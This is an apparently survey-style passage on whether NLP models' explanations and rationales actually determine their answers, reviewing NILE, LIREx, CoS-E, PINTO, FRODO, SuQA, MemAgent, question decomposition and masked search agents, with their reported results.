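*LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) includes another matched comparison. A generator writes candidate explanations around words that seem relevant to each label, and a selector passes one of them to the predictor. On SNLI, a predictor that reads only that explanation is 90.03% accurate, against 91.87% for one that also reads the pair. This small gap is weak evidence that the explanation is enough by itself, because the selector is an ordinary classifier that reads the pair, predicts the label and chooses the explanation to match. On MNLI the gap widens to 14 points (65.57% against 79.85%), so the pattern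 in NILE is not limited to NILE's generators.

### Erasing and shuffling the explanations

To find out whether the input-visible processors use the explanations, Kumar and Talukdar altered the input at test time. They erased the explanations, erased the pair, or shuffled the explanations across pairs. Shuffling preserved the form of the explanations because each was replaced with one for the same label, such as entailment. The table gives accuracy on the SNLI development set. Its last two rows show processors with additional training, described below.

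| Version | Unaltered | Explanations erased | Pair erased | Explanations shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE-NS Independent | 91.6 | 33.8 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| NILE-NS Aggregate | 91.6 | 33.8 | 74.5 | 89.6 |
| NILE-NS Append | 91.7 | 91.2 | 72.9 | 88.5 |
| NILE Independent | 91.3 | 33.8 | 46.1 | 35.3 |
| NILE Aggregate | 91.2 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 31.6 |

Append loses only half a point when the explanations are removed, so it is close to an ordinary classifier that sees only the pair. LIREx similarly falls from 91.87% to 91.07% on the SNLI test set. Both results are consistent with the high accuracy of predictors trained on explanations alone. The explanations contain enough information to do well, but a model that also sees the pair during training gains little from using them.

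The architecture of Independent and Aggregate guarantees that erasing the explanations reduces their accuracy to chance, so this drop does not show that they depend on the explanations completely. Independent scores the pair together with each explanation, and without the explanations its three inputs are identical, so it cannot favor any label. The scores with the pair erased are also hard to interpret, because these processors were never trained without it. Append gets 72.9% with the pair erased, while the version trained on explanations alone gets 88.5% on the same data.

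Shuffling is more revealing, because Independent still scores 88.1% when its explanations are about other people and events, so it can hardly be relying on their content. Kumar and Talukdar conclude that it uses their form. The processor can tell from a phrase like "doesn't mean" that it has a neutral explanation, and then it only has to decide from the sentence pair whether "neutral" is correct. The single word "neutral" would work as well as the explanation. Supplying all three forms prevents a processor that sees only the explanations from using form to find the answer, but a processor that also sees the input can use form to bypass the content.

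Current language models also tolerate some mismatch. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts containing worked examples with explanations, then randomly swapped the explanations among the examples. The models were partly robust to the swaps, although matching explanations did contribute to performance. However, the experiment tested explanations used as demonstrations, not a rationale for the question being answered.

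### Training on mismatched explanations

Kumar and Talukdar address this by training the processor on comparisons where form doesn't help. For a pair whose correct label is entailment, the processor must score the pair's own entailment explanation above random entailment explanations from other pairs. These explanations all have the same form, so the processor can only tell them apart by their content. The resulting version is called simply NILE. It exists for Independent and Aggregate but not for Append, because nothing in Append's design forces it to use the explanations.

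After this training, shuffling reduces Independent's accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is about chance. Its accuracy on the SNLI test set falls only slightly, from 90.91% to 90.73%, but on MNLI it falls from 74.84% to 72.91%. A predictor can therefore read the whole input and still depend on its rationale, with almost no loss of accuracy on data like its training data. The retrained version passes the test of necessity, which the original NILE-NS Independent largely fails.

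The shuffling test that NILE passes, though, checks only for the fault that its training targeted. An explanation from another pair usually mentions different people and objects, so a processor can reject it without following any argument. A processor could check whether the explanation and the pair share a topic, infer the label from the explanation's form, and then decide from the pair whether that label is correct. Its accuracy would be high on ordinary data and fall sharply under shuffling, as NILE's does, even though its answers came from the pair. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other biases may remain, but argue that the design at least makes them easy to look for.

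A stricter test would keep the topic and change the logic. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) propose one in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. They use the explanation to rewrite the hypothesis but never give it to the predictor, so its form cannot leak the label. If a model predicts that a premise entails "The dog is barking at the girl" and explains this with "The dog is an animal", it should also predict that the premise entails "The animal is barking at the girl". If it doesn't, its explanation does not fit its behaviour. They applied the test to a model with images as premises, not to NILE.

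Even when a predictor depends on the explanation, the explanation may omit other influences on the answer. Atanasova and colleagues looked for such omissions by inserting words into the input. In one case, changing "A tall person in a suit" to "A tall person in a blue suit" turned a model's answer from neutral to contradiction, but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention blue. They tested a system that, like NILE Independent, writes an explanation for each label and scores it together with the pair, though without the training on mismatched explanations. For 37% of e-SNLI test pairs, they found an insertion that changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation. The rates were 31% and 35% for two models that predict labels without using a generated explanation as input, so giving the predictor the explanation did not make the explanation more complete.

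## Commonsense questions whose explanations do not stand alone

Unlike the self-contained explanations in e-SNLI, everyday explanations assume that the listener has heard the question, and they leave out whatever it already said.

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), a dataset of human explanations for questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Crowd workers saw each question with its options and correct answer, highlighted the important words in the question, and wrote a short explanation of why the answer was the most appropriate. CoS-E v1.0 covers about 8,600 questions with three options each, and v1.11 covers about 11,000 with five.

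One question is "You can do knitting to get the feeling of what?", and its options include "relaxation" and "arthritis". The worker explained the answer, relaxation, by saying that you focus on a repetitive task. This makes sense to someone who knows the question is about knitting, but without the question, a repetitive task suggests arthritis at least as strongly.

Wiegreffe and colleagues use another item, which asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". A predictor given only the explanation and the options cannot determine whether the question is about people's aims, the taste of the food or the effects of the meal. Without the options, it also could not determine that the expected wording is "have fun". Other explanations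 contain the answer, such as "Backpacks are used on hikes" for a question about where a hiker put his food. In v1.0, 58% of the explanations do.

### Accuracy with and without the question

To measure what the question adds, Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. For each dataset they trained a rationale-only predictor (R→O, for rationale to output) and an input-visible one (IR→O), using human explanations for both training and testing. On CoS-E the rationale-only predictor still sees the answer options, but not the question. On e-SNLI it sees neither of the two input sentences. The table gives the accuracy (%) of both predictors and of a model that reads only the input.

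| Dataset | Input only | Explanation only (R→O) | Both (IR→O) | Gain from adding the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 97.67 | 98.72 | +1.05 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16 | 84.84 | 90.42 | +5.58 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75 | 68.63 | 80.84 | +12.21 |

The explanation helps prediction more than the question does on all three datasets, as expected, since its writer knew the answer. But on CoS-E, adding the question still helps considerably. Rajani and colleagues had found nearly the same gain on v1.0 with BERT, which scored 84.5% from the explanation and options and 89.8% with the question as well. When they replaced the explanation with the words that workers had highlighted in the question, the scores were 53.0% and 70.0%, so the highlighted words depended on the rest of the question far more than the written explanations did.

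Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that designers should not assume a rationale is sufficient by itself. That assumption suits tasks where a passage contains the answer, but an explanation of a reasoning problem often complements the question rather than replacing it. The researchers acknowledge that a dataset can ask for self-contained explanations, as e-SNLI did, but they consider answering without the question unnatural even then.

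When Rajani and colleagues tested people on CoS-E explanations without the questions, people picked the right answer only 52% of the time, far below BERT's 84.5%. BERT had trained on thousands of these explanations and may have learned the workers' habits, such as mentioning the correct option. If so, a rationale can be enough for a trained predictor but not for a human reader.

Some of the gap on v1.11 reflects poor explanations. They average 7 tokens, compared with 13 in v1.0, and Wiegreffe and colleagues included v1.0 because the v1.11 annotations are noisy. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that people checking 120 items judged only 30.0% of v1.11 explanations to add useful background knowledge, compared with 85.8% for ECQA, a later set of explanations for the same questions. Even v1.0 has uninformative explanations, such as "I consider it the best option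 because they have to ...", which Li, Tao and colleagues (2021) quote in *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction*.

The gain from seeing the question thus has two sources. The question can supply a fact that the writer reasonably left out, as with the knitting explanation. When the explanation is empty, the predictor has to answer from the question alone, bypassing the bottleneck completely. The accuracy figures don't separate these effects, and v1.11 also has more answer options, so its 12-point difference is not a reliable estimate of how much accuracy usually drops when a commonsense question is hidden.

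### When a model writes the explanations

In practice, no one who knows the answer is available to write the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a second T5-Base to write explanations from the question and options, then gave these explanations to the same predictors. Rationale-only accuracy fell to 53.47% on v1.0 and 45.45% on v1.11, well below the accuracy of the models that read only the question.

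Restoring the question helped surprisingly little. Judging from the reported scores, the input-visible predictor reached about 57% on v1.0 and 49% on v1.11, about 12 points below the question-only models. It had trained on human explanations, which nearly always favour the correct answer, so it probably learned to rely on explanations even when they were bad. A predictor that sees the input can correct for a bad explanation, but it also has to learn to recognise one.

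Rajani and colleagues found a similar reliance on explanations in a small test. After they rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, although the classifier still received the questions. Training on generated explanations raised BERT's accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on the v1.0 development set, but accuracy fell from 56.7% to 55.7% on the v1.11 test set.

Wiegreffe and colleagues instead used a single T5-Base that writes the answer and then an explanation. It scored 64.84% on v1.0, 11 points more than the two-stage system. Because the answer comes first, the written explanation cannot determine it, so they tested only whether the two are associated. In one test, they added noise to the input and found that answers and explanations broke down at about the same noise level. They describe this as a necessary check on faithfulness but not a sufficient one.

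### PINTO: less confidence when the rationale is damaged

Another response is to keep two stages, let the predictor see the question, and train it to use the rationale anyway. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) did this in *PINTO*. They generated rationales by prompting GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion parameters, with seven worked examples. They kept its parameters frozen, so it could not learn shortcuts from the training data or learn a code shared with the predictor.

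Like NILE, the system writes a rationale for every option, so that writing the rationales does not determine the answer in advance. For the question "If you have leftover cake, where would you put it?", it wrote "Refrigerator is used to store food" and "Oven is used to bake cakes". Both are true, and you can't tell which is relevant without the question. The predictor, a 220-million-parameter T5-Base, scores each option using the question, all the options and that option's rationale, and the system picks the option with the highest score.

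Training combines two losses. One is the usual loss for predicting the correct answer from intact rationales. The other applies to damaged rationales, in which the system either masks every token or replaces 30% of the tokens with random ones. For these, the predictor's target is a blend of the correct answer and a uniform guess:

target = (1 − ε) × (all probability on the correct option) + ε × (equal probability on every option).

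With five options and ε = 0.5, for example, the target is 60% for the correct option and 10% for each of the others. The predictor learns to be less certain when the rationale is missing or garbled. But the correct option still has the highest target, so this loss also trains the predictor to find the right answer without a usable rationale.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on CommonsenseQA and three other datasets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts. OpenBookQA has science questions with four options, and QASC has science questions with eight. The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over four runs.

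| Predictor (T5-Base) | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 58.68 | 58.12 | 55.85 | 35.58 |
| Rationales, ordinary training | 59.48 | 57.11 | 56.65 | 37.50 |
| Rationales, question randomly dropped in training | 59.64 | 51.45 | 57.55 | 35.37 |
| PINTO | 61.67 | 60.87 | 58.85 | 37.82 |

PINTO was two to three points more accurate than the question-only model. It also did best in all five tests on a dataset it had not trained on. For example, it scored 34.90% against 32.05% when trained on CommonsenseQA and tested on OpenBookQA. Using only one kind of damage gave slightly lower accuracy than using both on all four datasets.

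Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness with the leakage-adjusted score of Hase and colleagues, applied to the predictor's own answers. On CommonsenseQA, PINTO scored 24.22, against 18.75 with ordinary training. Token replacement alone produced most of this gain, scoring 22.54, while masking alone scored 17.44. But agreement between rationales and answers does not show that the predictor needed the rationales.

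In a more direct test, the rationale writer received a random question with the original options, and the predictor received the resulting rationales. Accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues stress that these drops are larger than the 0.88 and 0.35 points lost with ordinary training, but they are still very small. PINTO's accuracy on CommonsenseQA remained about 59%, no worse than the question-only model's, whereas NILE's fell to chance when its explanations came from other sentence pairs. The comparison is a little unfair to PINTO, because a rationale written for the wrong question may still state a useful fact about the option, such as what refrigerators are for.

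The size of the model that wrote the rationales also made little difference. On CommonsenseQA, PINTO scored 61.10% with rationales from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 61.32% with rationales from GPT-3 (175 billion), although GPT-3 scored 73.50% when it reasoned and answered by itself. Either the rationales contained little of GPT-3's knowledge or the predictor made little use of them. Human explanations from ECQA did raise accuracy, and PINTO gained more from them than the other predictors did, so its predictor made some use of rationales.

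### FRODO: a different answer for a different chain

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRODO, which has a stricter requirement. Its predictor must give a different answer to the same question when the reasoning changes.

The system has two separately trained models. An *inference module* generates a chain of reasoning, and a *reasoning module* uses both the question and the chain to produce an answer. GPT-3 supplied the training chains, which were correct, counterfactual (leading to another answer), or irrelevant. The inference module is first trained to imitate correct chains, then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the correct chain in each pair relative to the rejected one.

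One StrategyQA question asks whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. A correct chain points out that the party isn't registered there and that people who live in England can't vote there. A counterfactual chain asserts the opposite of both. Three losses teach the reasoning module to respond to the difference:

- The *language model loss* rewards "no" after the correct chain.
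- The *counterfactual loss* rewards "yes" after the counterfactual chain.
- The *margin-ranking loss* compares the score of "no" after the two chains. Its aim is to make that score higher after the correct chain by at least a set margin.

The counterfactual loss distinguishes FRODO from PINTO. A predictor that ignores the chain gives the same answer whichever chain it receives, so it cannot satisfy both of the first two losses. The same training also discourages the predictor from correcting bad chains, because it rewards following a chain whose claims are false. Good accuracy therefore depends on the inference module writing good chains.

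Paul and colleagues compared FRODO with a two-model system in which both models were trained with ordinary fine-tuning. They tested it on StrategyQA, OpenBookQA, QASC and QuaRel, which has two-option questions about how one quantity affects another. Each cell shows accuracy (%) with ordinary fine-tuning, then with FRODO.

| Model | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (770 million) | 63.6 → 68.4 | 77.7 → 83.4 | 65.5 → 70.2 | 59.4 → 64.2 |
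| T5-3B (3 billion) | 65.1 → 82.1 | 84.2 → 93.5 | 73.3 → 80.1 | 72.0 → 75.9 |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | 79.4 → 81.5 | 68.4 → 73.5 | 62.8 → 71.4 | 54.6 → 63.4 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 78.2 → 81.9 | 70.8 → 78.2 | 83.5 → 84.9 | 70.1 → 72.3 |

FRODO was more accurate in every case. With T5-large, removing the counterfactual loss lowered accuracy by about 3.1 points on average, removing the margin-ranking loss by 2.8, and removing DPO by just under 2. The gains were smaller on unfamiliar data. For a T5-3B model trained on OpenBookQA, accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 67.6% to 69.4%.

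Paul and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning chain by keeping the question and replacing the chain with a counterfactual one written by GPT-4. The resulting fall in accuracy is the *controlled indirect effect*. A larger fall means the answer follows the chain more closely.

| T5-3B version | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with chains | 32.2 | 29.2 |
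| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin-ranking loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

These effects are much larger than PINTO's drops, but the tests differ. A chain that supports another answer is more disruptive than a rationale for the wrong question. FRODO's dependence on the chain is still far from complete. If its StrategyQA accuracy before the substitution was near the 82% in the main results, it kept the original answer on roughly four questions in ten.

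The improvement on QuaRel was only two points. Paul and colleagues observe that the training rationales for multiple-choice questions often contain the answer, so the model with ordinary training learns to copy it. A copied answer depends on the chain even though the model has not reasoned over the steps, and the indirect effect does not distinguish copying from reasoning.

### Training pressure without a barrier

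These 2022 and 2024 results come from small fine-tuned predictors, so the accuracies don't show how current models would perform. The structural limitation applies at any model size, because both systems answer from p(A | Q, R) and their losses penalize only some ways of ignoring R during training. A predictor can achieve a low loss on the damaged or counterfactual rationales it trained on and still rely on the question for other inputs.

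Both designs also allow a hint in the question to change the answer without being mentioned in the rationale. The tests above would miss this because they change the rationale rather than the question. When Wang, Yao and colleagues used FRODO as a baseline for *CASE* in 2026, they changed the question but kept the chain fixed, and some of FRODO's answers still changed.

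## Multi-hop questions: hiding the documents but keeping the question

PINTO and FRODO let the predictor see everything the rationale writer saw. When the input includes documents, a designer can instead hide the documents and leave the question visible. Researchers have mostly tried this on *multi-hop* questions, which require a system to combine facts from several sentences or documents. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 such questions about Wikipedia articles, with the sentences that support each answer marked. In the usual version of the task, each question comes with ten paragraphs, only two of which contain the evidence.

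One question is "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in a film based on what novel?" A paragraph about Rowe lists his roles, and a paragraph about "The Golden Compass" names the novel it is based on. A third paragraph is a distraction about "Charlie St. Cloud", another film based on a novel. A good rationale needs only two facts, that Rowe plays Costa in "The Golden Compass" and that the film is based on "Northern Lights".

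A predictor that reads only those facts cannot determine whether to name the novel, the film, the actor or the role. Adding the question settles that without revealing anything from the documents. If the input Q consists of a question q, which defines the task, and documents D, which supply the evidence, the predictor answers from p(A | q, R). The documents can affect the answer only through R, as in FRESH's treatment of MultiRC. The predictor can still bypass R through the question, for instance when the question's wording prompts it to use a fact it learned in training.

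### Answering from a summary

Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize-then-Answer*, built a system of this kind called SuQA. A ranking model first cuts the ten paragraphs to three, which include both necessary ones 97.4% of the time. A summarizer receives the question and these paragraphs and generates a short explanation. The answer predictor then receives the question and the explanation.

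The summarizer began as a model that already wrote news summaries. Inoue and colleagues fine-tuned it on human-written explanations, which existed for only 2,379 training questions, about 3% of the total. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the summarizer tries out explanations and training favours those that earn a high reward. The reward combines three groups of scores:

- *Summary quality*: the explanation is short, rewords the paragraphs and stays relevant to them and the question.
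- *Sufficiency*: the predictor answers correctly from the explanation, and the explanation contains the correct answer.
- *Readability*: the explanation is grammatical and well formed.

The reward is a geometric mean of the scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. A summary that leads to a wrong answer therefore gets no reward, however short it is.

The predictor, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, stayed frozen during this training, so it could not learn a private code with the summarizer. It had also not yet trained on HotpotQA, which Inoue and colleagues hoped would make it less likely to guess correctly from a poor summary. For the final tests they used a version trained on HotpotQA, and repeated the tests with a stronger model, SAE-large. The table compares SuQA with the same predictors reading full paragraphs, and with a system that extracts sentences instead of rewriting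 them. F1 measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers. Crowd workers judged sufficiency on 200 questions per system.

| Text read with the question | Compression | Judged sufficient | F1, UnifiedQA | F1, SAE-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paragraphs | None | – | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Extracted sentences | 4.2 times | 70.0% | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Summary, before reinforcement learning | 11.2 times | 71.5% | 65.6 | 64.9 |
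| Summary, after reinforcement learning | 12.2 times | 72.5% | 67.6 | 66.8 |

Replacing the paragraphs with a summary one-twelfth as long raises UnifiedQA's F1 by 3.4 points but lowers SAE-large's by 3.9 points. A likely reason is that SAE-large has its own component for picking out relevant documents, so it gains less when another model removes the irrelevant ones but still loses accuracy when a summary omits something. The effect of hiding documents on accuracy therefore depends on the predictor as well as the rationale.

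Better summaries would help both predictors. On the questions with human-written explanations, UnifiedQA scored 85.2 with those explanations and 79.7 with the sentences people had marked as evidence. SAE-large scored 84.4 and 80.1. Extracted sentences often depend on their surroundings. A reader learns little from "His film roles include..." without the sentence naming the actor, whereas a summary can replace "his" with the name. As with human-marked words, though, these scores show only what an ideal summarizer could achieve.

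Without the documents, the predictor also cannot use the original evidence to correct or complete the summary. Given a question about which of two games came out first, the summarizer wrote that both appeared in 1996, although one dated from 1987. Inoue and colleagues found only one such invented fact in a sample of 30 summaries that crowd workers had judged insufficient. The most common fault, in 13 cases, was that the summary did not contain the answer.

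### Right answers from insufficient evidence

Hiding the documents did not force the predictor to combine the facts in the rationale. With extracted sentences, UnifiedQA answered 151 of the 200 judged questions correctly, but the sentences were insufficient for 27 of them. With summaries, it answered 145 correctly, but the summaries were insufficient for 17. Summaries therefore led to fewer correct answers overall but more that had sufficient support, 128 against 124. That difference is too small to establish that summaries produce more supported answers in general.

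Inoue and colleagues attribute the unsupported answers to *disconnected reasoning*. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) defines this as answering without using the information in one supporting fact to select and use the information in another. For example, if a rationale mentions only one novel, a predictor can answer a question that asks for a novel by naming it, even if nothing links it to Charlie Rowe. Seeing the question makes this easier because it reveals the type of answer needed. Shorter rationales contain fewer incidental clues, which may be why the summaries led to fewer unsupported answers and slightly lower F1.

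Like FRESH's selector, the summarizer may choose an answer before writing the summary, especially since it earns reward for including the correct one. To reduce summaries that contain no answer, Inoue and colleagues suggest that the predictor could first propose answers from the full paragraphs and pass them to the summarizer. That might raise accuracy, but the system would have candidate answers before it wrote its reasons.

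### When dropping text helps

Systems that only select sentences show more clearly what a predictor gains and loses when text disappears. Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, trained a model to pick a chain of related sentences leading from the question to the answer. A version of BERT then answers from the question and the chosen sentences. These are their results on HotpotQA:

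| Sentences read with the question | Average number | Contain the answer | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, selector reads each sentence alone | 1.7 | 72.5% | 60.2 |
| One chain, selector reads whole paragraphs | 1.5 | 74.1% | 65.5 |
| Five best chains combined | 3.2 | 88.1% | 70.3 |
| Sentences marked by people | 2.4 | 100% | 75.4 |

The first two selectors find the answer almost equally often, yet their F1 scores differ by five points. Chen and colleagues suggest that a selector without context picks distracting sentences, which share words with the question but do not lead to the answer. Combining five chains helps because a missing answer does more harm than an extra sentence or two. The human-marked sentences do best, with less text than the combined chains. Dropping text therefore helps when the selector removes distractions and keeps the evidence. But the table includes no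 predictor that read all the documents, so it does not show whether selection beats full access.

Some systems hide text for a practical reason. Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues (2020) used a BERT predictor in *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA* that can read at most 512 word-pieces, while the ten paragraphs average 1,106 tokens. Their system, Quark, scores every sentence for relevance and gives the predictor as many of the highest-scoring ones as fit. It also adds the title and first sentence of each paragraph it draws on, so that the predictor can resolve pronouns. Quark reached an F1 of 81.2, higher than earlier, more complex BERT systems.

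However, Quark shows its users a different text from the one its predictor read. After the predictor answers, another model rereads the original paragraphs along with the answer and picks the sentences that seem to support the answer. The predictor may have relied on other sentences in its 512 word-pieces. The evidence bottleneck makes the explanation faithful only if the user sees the same text as the predictor.

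### Notes on very long documents

Recent language models can read far more than 512 word-pieces, but similar designs remain useful for very long inputs. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers from the question and the memory alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole sequence of steps when the final answer is correct.

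On HotpotQA questions about long texts, a 14-billion-parameter version of MemAgent scored 80.5% with 7,000 tokens of text and 75.8% with 896,000. The model it was built from, given the full text directly, fell from 75.0% to 2.3%. Much of the difference may arise because MemAgent was trained on questions constructed in the same way. Without reinforcement learning, the memory still helped on these long texts, but scores fell substantially as the texts grew. On a benchmark with shorter and denser documents, the untrained memory made little difference or lowered the scores.

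The main risk is that the model discards a fact before it learns why the fact matters. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light et al., 2026) illustrates this with the question of which people Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel. A ship's log records the crew disappearing one by one, but identifying the stranger on board as Dracula requires other documents. MemAgent dropped the deaths from its memory before it reached that information. *MemReread* (2026) points out that a system can't recover evidence lost this way unless it can read the document again.

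Theologitis and colleagues therefore have their own system summarize every document twice. In the second round, the model rereads each document alongside its notes on all the others. The system correctly identified all 13 victims. But hidden documents cannot fully explain the failures, because all nine competing systems missed the deaths on the ship, including agents that could keep consulting the source text.

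### Subquestions in separate contexts

A multi-hop question can also be split into simpler questions. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compare ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question, using a language model with the same base model as Claude 1.3. Their example question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

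- *Chain-of-thought decomposition*: the model writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous text. It might ask when each band formed and answer 1996 and 2004.
- *Factored decomposition*: the model writes the same kind of subquestions but answers each in a fresh context, without the original question. A final step then combines the answers.

The final step of factored decomposition has a prompt containing the original question, the answer options, and all the subquestions with their answers, so it is not a rationale-only predictor. The method hides the original question from the stage that answers the subquestions, whereas SuQA hides documents from the stage that gives the final answer. In this experiment the model had to answer from its own knowledge, even on HotpotQA, so there were no documents to hide.

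The separation is meant to keep cues in the original question from influencing the facts in the rationale. If a user writes that the answer is probably "no", a model working in one continuous text may adjust the dates to fit that answer. Asking only "When was the band Paramore formed?" avoids this because the model doesn't see the user's suggestion.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They tested faithfulness by shortening the reasoning, corrupting it, and adding misleading cues to the prompt. In the second and third rows below, higher numbers mean the answer depends more on the reasoning.

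| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when every worked example has answer A (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

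Chain-of-thought decomposition uses subquestions without separate contexts, so it can be used to estimate what the separate contexts contribute. On the test with inserted mistakes, factored decomposition gains 24 points over chain of thought, but 19 of those come from the subquestion format. On the test with shortened reasoning, nearly all of the gain appears only when the contexts are separate. Separation helps most clearly against the suggested answer. The subquestion format alone makes the model more susceptible to this cue than ordinary chain of thought does, while separate contexts cut the loss from 29.1 points to 9.2. The other misleading cue had little effect on any of the methods.

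These differences are only estimates of the effect of hiding context, because factored decomposition also uses different prompts and revises its list of subquestions as answers arrive. The remaining loss of 9.2 points makes sense because the stages that write the subquestions and give the final answer both see the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the final step can still ignore subanswers that conflict with its bias.

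Separate contexts also account for 3.8 of the 4.2 points of lost accuracy. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing the problem. On average, factored decomposition was still two points more accurate than direct answering with worked examples (79.7%), but on OpenBookQA it scored 85.7% against 88.0% for direct answering. The results come from one 2023 model not specially trained in decomposition, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect that such training might change the trade-off.

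### Search agents that lose sight of old pages

A search agent answers a question by searching, opening pages and reasoning about what it finds, often over dozens of turns. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when old search results and page contents are hidden from the agent. The agent keeps the question, all its own reasoning, its past commands and the results of the last five turns. A short placeholder replaces each older result. Results make up over 85% of an agent's context, so this hides most of the text, but the agent can reopen any page.

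The experiments covered several search tools and models with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters. Most used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of documents. GAIA and xBench use the live web instead. BM25 is a simple keyword search, and AgentIR is a search model designed for agents. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and search tool or benchmark | Accuracy, everything visible (%) | Accuracy, old results masked (%) | Change (points) |
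|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, BM25 | 23.6 | 29.9 | +6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, AgentIR | 62.9 | 74.6 | +11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AgentIR | 79.4 | 79.5 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max, AgentIR | 80.5 | 84.3 | +3.8 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, AgentIR | 80.7 | 79.6 | −1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GAIA | 72.8 | 68.0 | −4.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, xBench | 70.0 | 78.0 | +8.0 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by how good the search tool is and how well the model filters the results. With a weak search tool, the context contains little useful evidence, so removing the rest helps only moderately. Masking helps most when a good search tool finds the evidence but the model struggles to separate it from irrelevant text. A stronger model can do the filtering itself, and masking may remove something the model would have used. For Qwen3.5-35B, masking corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer it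 spoiled, compared with about one for GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp-Plus.

Mid-range models show large gains in many configurations, but the evidence that masking harms strong models is weaker. The loss on GAIA is five questions out of 103, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max gained nearly four points despite a high starting accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast between GAIA and xBench to GPT-OSS-120B's lower starting accuracy on xBench, but a difference of under three points is a weak explanation for a swing of almost 13.

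To find out why agents can do without old results, the researchers measured attention at the start of each reasoning step. The agents' own earlier reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and the search results 25.6%, although the results were far longer. Most of the attention to results went to the latest ones, and agents seldom reopened pages from the middle of a search. This suggests that an agent reads a page, writes down what matters and then relies mainly on its notes, much as SuQA's predictor relies on a summary. However, attention to a text does not prove that it influenced the answer. Masking had also raised accuracy in all three configurations measured, so the data offer little evidence about why it sometimes lowers accuracy.

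Masking usually increased the number of searches and page openings, often by 20 to 70 per question on BrowseComp-Plus. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra searching rather than from a cleaner context. The bottleneck is also loose, because an agent that notices a gap in its notes can reopen the pages.

In one of the failures, GPT-OSS-120B had to find the month in which a celebrity couple's relationship ended. An interview said that it ended in June 2023 and that the husband announced this in August. The agent answered June with everything visible but August with masking, and Zhang and colleagues blame the loss of the search result that distinguished the two dates. But the agent had written both dates, with the distinction, in its reasoning on the third turn. The method never masks reasoning, so the correct fact should still have been visible when the agent answered from a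 more recent article about the announcement.

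## Ordinary language models, which see the question as they answer

Factored decomposition and masked search results both differ from how language models normally work. An ordinary model can still attend to the question when it writes its answer, so it is an input-visible predictor unless a developer intervenes, for example by masking the question at answer time. Models vary by task in how much they use this access and whether they use it for repair or as a shortcut.

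### Recovering facts that the chain lost

The best evidence of repair comes from logic puzzles. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) checked by hand 50 chains and answers that Llama3.1-8B wrote for each of six datasets. On each of the two mathematics and two commonsense datasets, at most one of the 50 had a wrong chain but a right answer. On the two logic datasets, ProofWriter and ProntoQA, 7 and 17 did. No correct chain in either logic dataset led to a wrong answer.

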